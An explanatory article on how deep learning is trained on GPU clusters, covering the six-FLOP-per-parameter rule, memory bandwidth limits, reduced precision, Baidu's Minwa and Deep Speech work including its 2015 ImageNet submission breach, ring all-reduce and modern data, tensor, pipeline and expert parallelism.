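# Training deep learning on GPU clusters, and whether optical computers could replace the GPUs

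## What training a neural network asks of a computer, and why GPUs do it

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning in which engineers fit very large mathematical models, called artificial neural networks, to data. This fitting is called training, and it produces chatbots, speech recognition systems and image generators. Engineers train most large networks on clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first built to draw pictures on screens. The Chinese search company Baidu helped establish this practice between 2013 and 2017. Since about 2014, some companies and forecasters have claimed that optical computers, which calculate with light, would replace GPUs for training. How plausible that is depends on the computation training requires, most of which is a single operation, multiplying matrices (rectangular tables of numbers).

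### Weights, gradients and one step of training

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and puts the sum through a nonlinear function (a common one turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged). The result becomes an input to neurons in the next layer. Training adjusts the weights, also called parameters, and a large language model has billions of them.

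The neurons are arranged in layers for speed because, as IEEE Spectrum's *The Future of Deep Learning Is Photonic* explains, layers let engineers treat all the sums in a layer as one piece of linear algebra. If a table W holds a layer's weights, with one column per neuron, and a table X holds the inputs, with one row per example, then the product Y = XW holds every neuron's sum for every example. Each entry in Y comes from multiplying one row of X, item by item, with one column of W and adding the results. Working through all the layers from input to output is called a forward pass. In a language model, each row belongs to one token (a word or a piece of a word), and the output is a set of probabilities for the next token.

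Training also needs a measure of how wrong the output is, called the loss, and the gradient, which is the set of rates at which the loss changes with each weight. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For example, a network with a single weight of 0.5 and an input of 2 outputs 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the correct answer is 3, the squared-error loss is (1 − 3)² = 4. The gradient is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8, so raising the weight lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.05, the weight rises by 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 to 0.9, the output becomes 1.8 and the loss falls to 1.44.

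A real run does this to all the weights at once, using the average gradient over a batch of examples, then repeats the step with a fresh batch. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained most of their models for 250,000 steps, each using a batch of about half a million tokens.

### Six FLOP per parameter per token

The unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point addition or multiplication. Suppose T tokens go together through a layer with p inputs and m neurons, and hence p × m weights. Each of the T × m outputs takes p multiplications and about p additions, so the forward pass takes about 2 × T × p × m FLOP, or 2 FLOP per weight per token.

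The backward pass works out the gradient, starting at the output and moving back through the layers. It arrives at our layer with a table G, which holds the rate of change of the loss with respect to each entry of Y. The chain rule of calculus then gives two products. Multiplying X (turned on its side) by G yields the gradient for the layer's weights, and multiplying G by W (also turned on its side) yields the table that the preceding layer needs. Both products have the same three dimensions as the forward one, so each costs another 2 FLOP per weight per token. The total is 6, and for a whole network:

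training compute ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues put the rule in this form for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

Nearly all the arithmetic is in the matrix products. In a layer with 8,192 inputs, each output takes 16,384 FLOP of multiplying and adding, and the nonlinear function adds one or a few more. The weight update happens once per batch, so its arithmetic is spread over hundreds of thousands of tokens.

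The rule leaves out part of attention, the operation that relates each token to others in the same text, and this part grows with the length of the text. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online book *How To Scale Your Model*, estimates the extra compute as the text length divided by eight times the width of the model, which is 12.5% for 8,192 tokens and a width of 8,192. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) used a fuller count for three of Meta's Llama 2 models and found 1.12 to 1.20 times as many FLOP as the rule gives. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts the share at about 2% for a model whose tokens attend only to tokens in the same document. Even the omitted part consists mostly of matrix products. An error of 10 or 20% hardly matters when comparing models that differ tenfold in compute. Mixture-of-experts models need a larger correction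 because they send each token through only a fraction of their weights, so for them N has to be the number of weights active per token.

### From FLOP to GPU-days

*Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss language model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developers' more detailed estimate is 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 7% higher.

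How long this takes depends on the speed of the chip. NVIDIA's H100, a GPU for data centers, has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second (989 teraFLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers. No training run sustains that peak. Utilization is the share of it that goes into useful training arithmetic, and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* suggests assuming 30% for large language models. At that rate, one H100 does about 2.56 × 10¹⁹ useful FLOP a day, and the Apertus run would need about 246,000 GPU-days, or 60 days on 4,096 GPUs.

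The developers used GPUs of the same generation and reported about 6 million GPU-hours, or 250,000 GPU-days. An estimate based on a guessed utilization would not usually agree this closely. The developers' figure also leaves out failures and downtime. With overheads, they estimate about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs.

Reported utilization varies widely. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38 to 43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 on H100s, *EngGPT2* (2026) gives an average of 21% on the older A100, and *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56% on H100s. Comparing these percentages across chips can mislead because the chips have different peak speeds. The Beam developers also reached only 21%, but on NVIDIA's B300, which peaks at 2,250 teraFLOP/s, so each GPU did about 470 teraFLOP/s of useful work. Llama 3.1 reached about 425 teraFLOP/s per H100 at its best utilization of 43%.

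Part of the shortfall exists because the advertised speed is higher than the chip reaches even under favorable conditions. *LLMQ* (2025) reports 270 of the advertised 362 teraFLOP/s for one large matrix multiplication on a single NVIDIA L40S, with no network communication or other operations to slow it down. The rest of the shortfall comes from waiting for memory, communication between chips, and work that the hardware cannot spread evenly over its cores.

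### Why a GPU and not a CPU

The central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in every computer, has relatively few cores, and its designers devote much of each core to running one sequence of instructions quickly, whatever the instructions are. Matrix multiplication gains little from this. Every entry of Y is computed the same way and none depends on another, so the way to speed it up is to compute thousands of entries at the same time.

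A GPU is designed to do many calculations in parallel. The H100 has 132 multiprocessors, each with its own arithmetic units. According to AI Engineer's account of a conference talk, one core of an AMD server CPU runs two threads (streams of instructions) in parallel, while a whole H100 runs more than 16,000. This comparison illustrates how the designs differ but doesn't measure performance. An early experiment provides better evidence. Google had used 16,000 CPU cores in 1,000 machines to train a network with over a billion parameters in a few days. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) trained networks of that size in a couple of days on three servers with four consumer GPUs each.

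Besides ordinary arithmetic units, recent GPUs contain matrix units, which NVIDIA calls Tensor Cores. One instruction to a Tensor Core multiplies and adds small blocks of numbers (4 × 4, for example), while an ordinary unit handles single pairs. NVIDIA puts the floating-point speed of the A100's Tensor Cores at 8 to 16 times that of its ordinary cores working on 32-bit numbers. The memory must also supply numbers fast enough to keep up. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide*, an A100 has 80 gigabytes of memory that delivers up to 2,039 gigabytes per second, plus a 40-megabyte store on the chip itself. Data still takes time to arrive, so while some threads wait, a multiprocessor runs others.

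The GPU's remaining advantage is that people can program it. In 2007 NVIDIA released CUDA, a tool for programming GPUs, which let researchers write their own routines for a chip sold in shops. Good routines were hard to write, though. Coates and colleagues' first attempt at computing a layer reached 300 billion FLOP per second on GPUs capable of more than a trillion. They reached 700 to 885 billion on the main operations by changing the network, grouping neurons that share inputs so that the work became a set of dense matrix products. Hardware has influenced the design of networks ever since. How To Scale Your Model attributes the dominance of matrix-heavy networks in large part to how well matrix multiplication scales on hardware. A new kind of computer would therefore start with networks that engineers had already shaped to suit GPUs.

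These features are not unique to GPUs. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which was never a graphics chip, also combines matrix units with fast memory. The v6e version has a 16-bit peak of about 910 teraFLOP/s, close to the H100's.

### When the data arrives too slowly

A chip's memory bandwidth is the speed at which it can read and write its memory. *All About Rooflines*, in How To Scale Your Model, gives a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100. Dividing the chip's peak speed by this bandwidth gives about 295 FLOP per byte. A calculation that does fewer FLOP than this for each byte it moves will leave the arithmetic units idle part of the time. The number of FLOP a calculation does per byte moved is its arithmetic intensity. Its attainable speed is the smaller of the chip's peak speed and the arithmetic intensity multiplied by the bandwidth.

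For matrix multiplication, the intensity depends on the size of the matrices. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes 2n³ FLOP. The chip has to read two matrices and write one, which moves 6n² bytes at 2 bytes per number. The intensity is therefore n/3, and on an H100 the crossover is at n ≈ 890. The table shows three cases, calculated from the H100's peak speed and bandwidth.

| Multiplication (16-bit numbers) | FLOP per byte | Time for arithmetic | Time for memory |
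|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 by 256 × 256 | 85 | 0.03 microseconds | 0.12 microseconds |
| One row of 8,192 numbers by 8,192 × 8,192 | 1 | 0.14 microseconds | 40 microseconds |
| 8,192 × 8,192 by 8,192 × 8,192 | 2,731 | 1,112 microseconds | 120 microseconds |

With the small matrices, the chip can reach at most 29% of its peak, and in practice it would do worse because so small a job leaves some multiprocessors idle. With the single row, the chip reads 67 million weights and uses each of them only once. Something similar happens when a chatbot writes text for one user, one token at a time. In the last case, the chip uses each weight 8,192 times, and arithmetic takes nine times as long as memory traffic. Training resembles this last case because it processes thousands of tokens together in each layer, which is a large part of why GPUs can come near their peak during training.

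Other operations always fall below the threshold, so memory limits their speed. The function that sets negative numbers to zero does 0.25 FLOP per byte in NVIDIA's guide, and layer normalization, which rescales the numbers between layers, does fewer than 10. These operations make up a tiny share of the arithmetic but a larger share of the time, and a faster way of multiplying matrices would not speed them up. It would also raise the threshold for everything else. The threshold has already risen from 139 FLOP per byte on NVIDIA's V100 to 153 on the A100 and 295 on the H100, because arithmetic has sped up more than memory. On a chip with ten times the H100's arithmetic speed and the same memory bandwidth, it would be almost 3,000, which is more than even the largest matrix product in the table reaches.

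### Fewer bits per number

Engineers can ease both limits by storing each number in fewer bits. A 32-bit number can take about 4.3 billion different values, a 16-bit number 65,536, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number 16. Halving the bits halves the bytes the chip has to move. It also makes the multiplying circuits smaller, so more of them fit on the chip, and reduces the energy they use. On the TPU v5e, going from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles the peak speed. Epoch AI notes that researchers rarely trained in 16 bits before 2019, and that PyTorch, a widely used software library for deep learning, began to do so automatically on suitable hardware in mid-2020.

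Networks tolerate this partly because a training step is already a rough estimate. The gradient comes from a sample of the data, so it contains random error, and rounding adds a little more. Rounding errors also tend to cancel in long sums. If they are independent and go up as often as down, the error in a sum of 8,192 products is typically about 90 times (the square root of 8,192) the error in one product, compared with 8,192 times in the worst case.

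In 16-bit arithmetic, rounding can erase a small number when it is added to a much larger one. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next value above 1 is about 1.008, so adding an update of 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1, even after a million such additions. Training programs therefore commonly keep a 32-bit copy of the weights and apply the updates to that copy. For the same reason, Tensor Cores can multiply 16-bit inputs and add up the products in 32 bits.

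IEEE Spectrum's 2021 article treated 8 bits as too few for training, but *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) measures the speed of training a model of 8 billion parameters with 4-bit numbers. These 4-bit numbers are the inputs to the multiplications. Small groups of them share a scaling factor, which extends their range, and the sums of their products have many more bits. A device whose sums were accurate to only 4 bits would be much less precise, so the success of 4-bit training on GPUs is no evidence that such a device could train a network.

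## Baidu's GPU clusters, 2013 to 2017

By the early 2010s a single GPU was too slow to train the largest neural networks, so researchers had to split the training of one network across several GPUs. The arithmetic was easy to divide, but the GPUs had to exchange results at every step, and ordinary computer networks were far too slow for that. Scientists who ran simulations on supercomputers had faced the same problem for decades, and Baidu's engineers largely borrowed their solutions.

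### The Stanford cluster

In 2013, Coates and colleagues used three GPU servers in place of Google's 1,000 machines. The servers belonged to a 16-server cluster at Stanford University, and their GPUs were NVIDIA GTX 680s with 4 gigabytes of memory each.

In data parallelism, the obvious way to use such a cluster, each GPU holds a copy of the whole model and computes a gradient from its own share of the batch. The GPUs then average their gradients so that every copy makes the same update. Coates and colleagues worked out why this would fail on ordinary equipment. A network of 250 million parameters takes up 1 gigabyte. Their GPUs could compute the network's gradient in milliseconds per image, but copying a gigabyte to another machine over standard Ethernet takes at least 8 seconds.

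They used model parallelism instead, in which each GPU holds a different part of the network and all of them work on the same examples. With a grid of four GPUs, for example, each would take a 100 × 100 pixel quarter of a 200 × 200 image, along with the neurons for that quarter. Only neurons near a border need data from another GPU. This moves much less data, but the GPUs have to exchange it during every pass through the network, so delays matter as well as volume. The team dealt with this using InfiniBand and MPI, two tools from supercomputing. InfiniBand is a network link, which in their cluster carried 56 gigabits per second with delays of microseconds. MPI (Message Passing Interface) is standard software for exchanging blocks of data between programs on different machines.

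The team could train a network with 11.2 billion parameters in about three days on the full cluster of 64 GPUs. Small networks gained little from the extra GPUs, presumably because each GPU had too little arithmetic to do between data exchanges.

The larger network wasn't any better, though. The researchers trained their networks on unlabeled images from YouTube and then looked for single neurons that responded to particular objects. In a network with 1.8 billion parameters, the best neuron distinguished human faces from other images with 88.2% accuracy, compared with 64.7% for guessing. The best neuron in the 11.2-billion-parameter network reached 86.5%, and the larger network also did worse on cats and upper bodies. Coates and colleagues concluded that they could now train very large networks but hadn't found an algorithm and architecture that made good use of the size.

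Several people who had worked on the Stanford cluster soon moved to Baidu. According to The Next Platform, Bryan Catanzaro, who had worked on it while at NVIDIA, was the first employee of Baidu's Silicon Valley AI Lab after Andrew Ng, Baidu's chief scientist, and Adam Coates, who led the lab's research.

### Minwa and Deep Image

A different Baidu team, led by Ren Wu, built a larger machine for recognizing images. The project began in October 2013, and *Deep Image* (2015) describes the result. The machine, Minwa, had 144 NVIDIA Tesla K40m GPUs, four in each of 36 servers, and 56-gigabit InfiniBand connected the servers. Its peak was about 0.6 petaFLOP/s on 32-bit numbers. A single H100 has a higher peak, although on 16-bit numbers.

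Minwa's software could use data parallelism throughout a network or combine it with model parallelism. Combining them makes sense because image networks contain two very different kinds of layer. A convolutional layer applies a small set of weights at many positions in the image. A layer with 512 filters, each covering 3 × 3 positions in 512 channels, has 2.4 million weights and, on a 14 × 14 grid, uses each one 196 times per image. A fully connected layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 neurons has 16.8 million weights and uses each one once per image.

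Data parallelism suits the convolutional layer because the GPUs exchange one gradient per weight, and the layer has few weights relative to the amount of arithmetic it requires. In the fully connected layer, the GPUs would have to exchange 16.8 million gradients. Splitting that layer's neurons among the GPUs avoids this exchange because each weight is then stored on only one GPU. The GPUs have to share the layer's inputs instead, which come to 4.2 million numbers for a batch of 1,024 images.

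With 64 GPUs, Minwa ran 47 times as fast as with one, which is 73% of a perfect speed-up. The time needed to reach 80% accuracy is a more demanding test, because a cluster can process more images per second while the model learns less from each. On this measure, 32 GPUs were 24.7 times as fast as one, or 77% of a perfect speed-up.

The team tested its networks on ImageNet, a set of labeled photographs that researchers used for an annual contest. A program had to assign each photograph to one of 1,000 categories, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs whose correct category was not among its five best guesses. Google won the 2014 contest with a top-5 error of 6.66%. Baidu's team reported 5.98% in January 2015, 5.33% in February and 4.58% in May. By then Microsoft had reached 4.94% and Google 4.82%, so Baidu appeared to have the best result. MIT Technology Review's *Baidu’s Artificial-Intelligence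 Supercomputer Beats Google at Image Recognition* (2015) credited the machine in its headline.

### The excess test submissions

Contestants did not have the answers for ImageNet's test images. They sent their programs' guesses to a server, which returned the score, and the rules allowed two submissions a week. On 2 June 2015, ImageNet (2015) announced that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, when the limit would have allowed about 48. The team made more than 40 of the submissions within five days in March.

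Baidu had admitted the breach the day before. In a note added to the paper, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Baidu apologizes for exceeding submission limit for ImageNet challenge* (2015), the team apologized for the "mistake" and said it had made over 200 submissions. The organizers concluded that the results were not directly comparable with other teams' and asked the team to make no submissions for 12 months. Baidu's own inquiry found that a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit. The company then dismissed Wu, according to VentureBeat's *Baidu fires researcher who told subordinates to break rules*, though AIwire (2015) reported that he denied breaking any rules. In July the authors withdrew the paper, citing a mistake related to the ImageNet server.

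The organizers described two ways that extra submissions can help a team. The team can submit many similar programs and report the one that happens to score highest, or it can use the test scores to decide which methods to develop further.

The test set had 100,000 images, so a program with a true error rate of 4.8% would typically score within about 0.07 percentage points of that. The luckiest of 200 equally good programs would beat the average by about 0.19 points, or by less if they tended to fail on the same images, as similar programs do. By this rough estimate, luck could account for much of Baidu's 0.24-point lead over Google, but for little of the drop in error from Google's 6.66% the year before.

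The second advantage has no comparable limit, because it depends on what the team did with the scores. On 7 April, CECA (2015), a research center at Peking University, posted the abstract of a talk by Wu, which gives an error of 4.83%. That is half a percentage point below February's figure, and the burst of submissions came between the two, in March. The timing is suspicious, but the team was also improving its system over those weeks. The blog post *AI 'cheating' scandal makes computer science sound like a sport* (2015) calls Wu's explanation plausible and points out that looking at the scores too often to learn about a model is very different from doing so to game the test.

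Minwa's speed-up doesn't depend on the test server, so the excess submissions don't cast doubt on it. The claim that more compute produced the record is much weaker, partly because all three of Baidu's error rates date from the period of those submissions. Even without the breach, the comparison would not have isolated the effect of compute, because Baidu's network was larger than its predecessors, used higher-resolution images and trained on more altered copies of each image. Minwa made all of this feasible, and *Deep Image* calls the approach "brute force". But the paper concedes that others might get the same results with less computation and more human effort, and Google and Microsoft had come within 0.4 points without Minwa. It seems fair to conclude that Minwa let the team try computationally demanding methods quickly, but that nobody can tell how much this improved accuracy.

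### Deep Speech and the limit on batch size

The Silicon Valley lab worked on speech recognition, and its papers explain more clearly what limits the size of a cluster. In *Deep Speech*, Hannun, Case and colleagues (2014) typically split each batch over only two or four GPUs. Doubling both the number of GPUs and the batch size cut training time by less than half, because a gradient averaged over twice as many examples is not twice as useful. Its random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes a batch four times as large. Keeping the batch size the same and giving each GPU fewer examples made the matrices so small that memory bandwidth limited the speed.

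To use more GPUs, Baidu's researchers also split the model. One layer of the network processed a recording step by step in both directions, and each step depended on the one before it. One GPU worked forward through the first half of the recording while another worked backward through the second half. When both reached the midpoint, they exchanged results and each went back over its own half in the other direction, so both always had work to do.

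A year later the lab had gone back to plain data parallelism, with faster communication. Google's earlier system had used parameter servers, machines that store the weights and update them whenever a worker sends in a gradient. Workers don't wait for each other, so some gradients are based on outdated weights. In *Deep Speech 2*, Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015) trained synchronously, with all GPUs adding up their gradients and making the same update before starting the next step. They found that this needed fewer steps for the same number of GPUs and, just as important to them, that it gave the same result every time. When two identical runs differed, the cause was often a serious bug.

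The system ran at about 50 teraFLOP/s on 16 GPUs, or 3 teraFLOP/s per GPU, roughly half the theoretical peak. Training a model took three to five days, compared with three to six weeks on one GPU. A poster on *Deep Speech 2* reports that the speed per GPU stayed at 3 teraFLOP/s up to 128 GPUs.

That last figure comes from a test of weak scaling, in which the total work grows with the number of GPUs. Each GPU always had 64 examples, so the batch grew to 8,192 examples on 128 GPUs. For their actual models, Amodei and colleagues used batches of 512 or 1,024 because these gave the best final result. At 64 examples per GPU, a batch of 1,024 occupies 16 GPUs. Spreading it over 128 would have left each GPU with eight examples and brought back the small-matrix problem. The network hardware could therefore support eight times as many GPUs as the training method could use.

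### Ring all-reduce, step by step

In synchronous training, every GPU needs the sum of all the gradients. All-reduce computes this sum and leaves a copy on each GPU. The simplest method is to send every gradient to one GPU, which adds them up and sends the result back. With four GPUs, the central one receives three full gradients and sends out three copies of the sum. With 64, it receives and sends 63, while most of the other links sit idle.

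The Silicon Valley lab used a ring instead. In a ring of four GPUs, each GPU sends only to the next one, and GPU 4 sends to GPU 1. Each GPU cuts its gradient into quarters a, b, c and d. In the first step, GPU 1 sends its a, GPU 2 its b, GPU 3 its c and GPU 4 its d, all at the same time. Each GPU adds the quarter it receives to its own version of that quarter, then passes the sum on in the next step. The table shows the sum each GPU has just formed, so "a from 1, 2" means the sum of quarter a from GPUs 1 and 2.

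| After step | GPU 1 | GPU 2 | GPU 3 | GPU 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d from 4, 1 | a from 1, 2 | b from 2, 3 | c from 3, 4 |
| 2 | c from 3, 4, 1 | d from 4, 1, 2 | a from 1, 2, 3 | b from 2, 3, 4 |
| 3 | b from all | c from all | d from all | a from all |

After three steps, each GPU has one finished quarter. Over the next three steps, the GPUs pass these quarters around the ring without adding anything. GPU 4 sends the finished a to GPU 1, which stores it and passes it to GPU 2, which passes it to GPU 3. The other quarters travel the same way, so after six steps every GPU has all four sums.

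Each GPU has sent six quarters, or 1.5 times the size of the gradient. With N GPUs (N here is the number of GPUs, not of parameters), the gradient has N pieces, and each half of the procedure takes N − 1 steps. Each GPU therefore sends

2 × (N − 1) × (S / N) = 2(N − 1)/N × S,

where S is the size of the gradient in bytes. The Japanese company Preferred Networks gives the same formula in its description of the method. The factor is 1.5 for four GPUs and 1.97 for 64, and it never reaches 2. Adding GPUs barely increases the amount each one has to send, because the pieces get smaller as their number grows.

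The number of steps does keep growing. Every step involves a fixed delay, or latency, however small the piece is. If L is this delay and B the speed of a link, then

time ≈ 2(N − 1) × L + 2(N − 1)/N × S/B.

The gradient of a network with 200 million parameters takes up 800 megabytes in 32-bit numbers. A link of Minwa's speed carries 56 gigabits, or 7 gigabytes, per second, so sending the gradient once takes 114 milliseconds. The next table compares the ring with the central GPU, which receives every gradient and then sends out the sums. Both calculations use an assumed delay of 10 microseconds per step.

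| GPUs | Ring, sending data | Ring, delays | Central GPU, sending data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 171 ms | 0.06 ms | 0.69 s |
| 16 | 214 ms | 0.3 ms | 3.4 s |
| 64 | 225 ms | 1.3 ms | 14.4 s |
| 1,024 | 228 ms | 20 ms | 234 s |

With 64 GPUs, the ring is 64 times as fast. Its delays are negligible at that size, but at about 11,000 GPUs they would equal the time spent transferring data. For small gradients, they reach that point with far fewer GPUs. A layer with 10,000 weights has 40 kilobytes of gradients, which 64 GPUs could exchange in 11 microseconds without delays, but the 126 steps add 1,260 microseconds. Engineers therefore combine the gradients of many layers into one large all-reduce.

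The formula also assumes that all links are equally fast and that no GPU is late, which isn't true of real clusters. Amodei and colleagues reported the total time their program spent in all-reduce during one pass through their English data. If that pass covered all 8 million recordings, each all-reduce took about 0.18 seconds on 16 GPUs and 0.43 seconds on 128, although each GPU had only 6% more data to send. Slower links between servers and waiting for the slowest GPU probably explain most of the extra time.

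They also compared their program with the all-reduce in OpenMPI, a widely used version of MPI. Theirs was about 20 times as fast on four or eight GPUs within a server and two to four times as fast on 64 or 128. The speedup came from the ring and also from avoiding unnecessary copying between GPU and CPU memory. Such copying would matter most inside a single server, where the speedup was largest. On the 8 or 16 GPUs that the lab normally used, the new all-reduce made whole training runs 2.5 times as fast.

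Communication also limits how much a faster processor could speed up training. Suppose that each of 64 GPUs needs 500 milliseconds to compute the gradient in the example above and then 225 milliseconds to exchange it. A chip with ten times the arithmetic speed would cut the step from 725 to 275 milliseconds, which makes training only 2.6 times as fast. Some of the exchange can happen during the computation, because the backward pass finishes the last layer's gradients first, and the GPUs can send these while they compute the rest. If the two overlapped completely, a step would take 500 milliseconds on the GPUs and at least 225 on the faster chip, so training would be at most 2.2 times as fast unless the network also became faster.

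### How the method spread

In early 2017, Baidu published an explanation of ring all-reduce and two pieces of software. Baidu did not invent the method, which insideHPC's *Baidu Releases Fast Allreduce Library for Deep Learning* (2017) describes as well known in supercomputing but "underused in deep learning". The software consisted of baidu-allreduce, a small library offered as a template for developers of deep learning software, and a modified version of TensorFlow, Google's program for building and training networks. Baidu reported that 40 GPUs trained a network 31 times as fast as one, which is 78% of a perfect speed-up. The Next Platform wrote that the company had demonstrated training on 256 GPUs the year before.

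The ring was attractive partly because it left the mathematics of training unchanged. Andrew Gibiansky, a research scientist at Baidu, told Tom's Hardware that it kept the predictable behavior of synchronous training while greatly reducing communication time. A researcher could expect a program that worked on one GPU to behave on 40 as it would on one GPU with a larger batch.

The taxi company Uber built its own library, Horovod, from Baidu's version of TensorFlow. To use several GPUs with TensorFlow's existing tools, users had to rewrite much of their code, and according to *Horovod* (2018), the paper that introduced the library, many researchers stayed with one slow GPU instead. With Horovod they had to change only a few lines. NVIDIA included a ring all-reduce in NCCL, its library for communication between GPUs, so by 2018 engineers could use the method without writing it themselves.

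The limit on batch size was also looser than Baidu's speech models had suggested. *Highly Scalable Deep Learning Training System with Mixed-Precision* (2018) trained two image networks with batches of about 64,000 examples and no loss of accuracy. It used 16-bit arithmetic and LARS, which chooses a separate step size for each layer, and combined NCCL's ring with an all-reduce of its own. At 64 examples per GPU, a batch of that size would occupy about a thousand GPUs, compared with 16 for Deep Speech 2.

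## How training is divided among tens of thousands of accelerators today

Each GPU in Baidu's speech cluster held a complete copy of the network. The largest language models are far too big to fit on one GPU, so engineers now divide the model among many GPUs, usually in several ways at once. They decide where to use each method mostly by how fast the GPUs can exchange data.

### Sixteen bytes per parameter

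Suppose GPUs train a trillion-parameter model with 16-bit arithmetic. For each parameter, the training program stores a 16-bit weight (2 bytes), a 16-bit gradient (2 bytes), a 32-bit copy of the weight (4 bytes) and the optimizer state. For Adam, a common method for updating weights, this state is two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square, which Adam uses to set the size of each update. Stored as 32-bit numbers, the two averages take another 8 bytes. The total is 16 bytes per parameter, or 16 terabytes for the model.

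An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025), which describes the software Meta wrote to train its Llama 4 models, puts the memory available to a training job at about 60 gigabytes per H100. At 60 gigabytes each, it takes at least 267 GPUs just to store the model. The GPUs also have to keep the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, until the backward pass uses them, although they can discard some and compute them again.

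### Sharded data parallelism

Under plain data parallelism, every GPU would hold the same 16 terabytes. In sharded data parallelism, each GPU still works on its own examples, but it permanently stores only a share, or shard, of the weights, gradients and optimizer state. With 1,024 GPUs, a shard takes up about 16 gigabytes. Before a GPU computes a layer, it collects that layer's weights from the other GPUs. It deletes them afterward and collects them again for the backward pass. When the GPUs add up their gradients, each receives only the sums for its own shard and updates only those weights.

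These exchanges are the two halves of an all-reduce, used separately. The first half adds up the gradients, and the second distributes the results. In each training step, full sharding uses the first half once and the second half twice, so each GPU sends about three times the size of the model, compared with two times for an ordinary all-reduce.

For our model, that is about 6 terabytes per step. A typical link between servers carries 50 gigabytes per second, so the exchange takes 120 seconds, no matter how few tokens the GPU processes. An H100 that does 400 teraFLOP/s of useful work (about 40% utilization) takes 0.015 seconds per token, so it needs about 8,000 tokens to stay busy for that long. A batch of 4 million tokens would keep only 500 GPUs busy, and they would take 19 years to train on 20 trillion tokens.

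Sharding also has to suit the optimizer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in which most of the weights are trained with an optimizer called Muon. Adam updates each weight separately, so a shard can end anywhere, but Muon needs the gradient of a whole weight matrix at once. DeepSeek's engineers therefore assigned complete matrices to each GPU, which typically took less than 10% extra memory. They also stopped using the ring for most of the gradients. They send these in 16 bits to halve the traffic, and a ring would round the running sum to 16 bits at every GPU. Instead, each GPU receives all the contributions to its shard directly and adds them up in 32 bits.

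### Tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism splits individual weight matrices across GPUs. A transformer is a stack of blocks, and much of the arithmetic in each block comes from two successive matrix multiplications. In Falcon-180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters, the first multiplication turns 12,288 numbers per token into 49,152, and the second turns them back into 12,288, according to *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024). With eight GPUs, each GPU computes an eighth of the 49,152 intermediate values and holds the part of the second matrix that multiplies them. It then calculates what its values contribute to all 12,288 outputs, and an all-reduce adds up the eight contributions.

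This all-reduce happens in every block, in both the forward and the backward pass, and the next block can't start without the result. Per token, each GPU sends 43 kilobytes and does 302 million FLOP, which takes an H100 about 0.75 microseconds at 400 teraFLOP/s. NVIDIA's NVLink connects the GPUs within a server, and Si and colleagues put it at about eight times the speed of the network between servers. Sending the data takes 0.11 microseconds over NVLink at 400 gigabytes per second. Between servers, at 50 gigabytes per second, it takes 0.86 microseconds, which is longer than the arithmetic. Tensor parallelism therefore works well only among GPUs connected by NVLink, which in an H100 server means eight GPUs.

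Adding GPUs also reduces the arithmetic each one does, but hardly reduces the data it has to send. Splitting the matrices along both rows and columns helps, because the data per GPU then falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of GPUs, though the arithmetic still falls faster. Meta's engineers hide part of the delay by having GPUs multiply the pieces that have arrived while others are still in transit. In a test on one server, this made the operation 1.57 times as fast.

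### Pipeline parallelism

In pipeline parallelism, each GPU (or group of GPUs) holds a few consecutive layers and passes its output to the next. For Falcon-180B, the forward pass sends 12,288 numbers per token across each boundary, and the backward pass sends as many gradients the other way. The amount doesn't depend on how many layers lie between the boundaries, so a pipeline can run over slower links.

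The difficulty is that a GPU with late layers has nothing to do until the early layers have finished. Engineers cut the batch into microbatches, so that the first GPU can start on the second microbatch while the second GPU works on the first. With P stages and m microbatches, the share of time the GPUs spend idle is

(P − 1) / (P − 1 + m).

In a pipeline with eight stages and eight microbatches, the GPUs are idle 47% of the time. This falls to 18% with 32 microbatches and 10% with 64. Giving each GPU several separate groups of layers also reduces idle time, because each microbatch then passes through the pipeline several times and the GPUs wait less for their first one. With four groups per GPU and 32 microbatches, the GPUs are idle 5% of the time, but they send about four times as much data through the pipeline.

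A newer schedule removes the idle time entirely. During the backward pass, other GPUs wait only for the gradient that goes to the preceding layer. Only the weight update uses the gradient for a layer's own weights, so a GPU can compute that gradient later, when it would otherwise be idle. This requires about twice as much memory for activations and at least 2P − 1 microbatches.

All of these schedules need many microbatches, but the size of the batch limits how many there can be. If 64 copies of a model share a batch of 4 million tokens and each copy splits its share into 32 microbatches, each microbatch has about 2,000 tokens. Much smaller microbatches would again make the matrices so small that the GPU has to wait for data from its memory.

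### Expert parallelism

In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers have many alternative sets of weights, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts its training compute at 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 2,448 billion for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. DeepSeek trained V3 on just 2,048 NVIDIA H800s.

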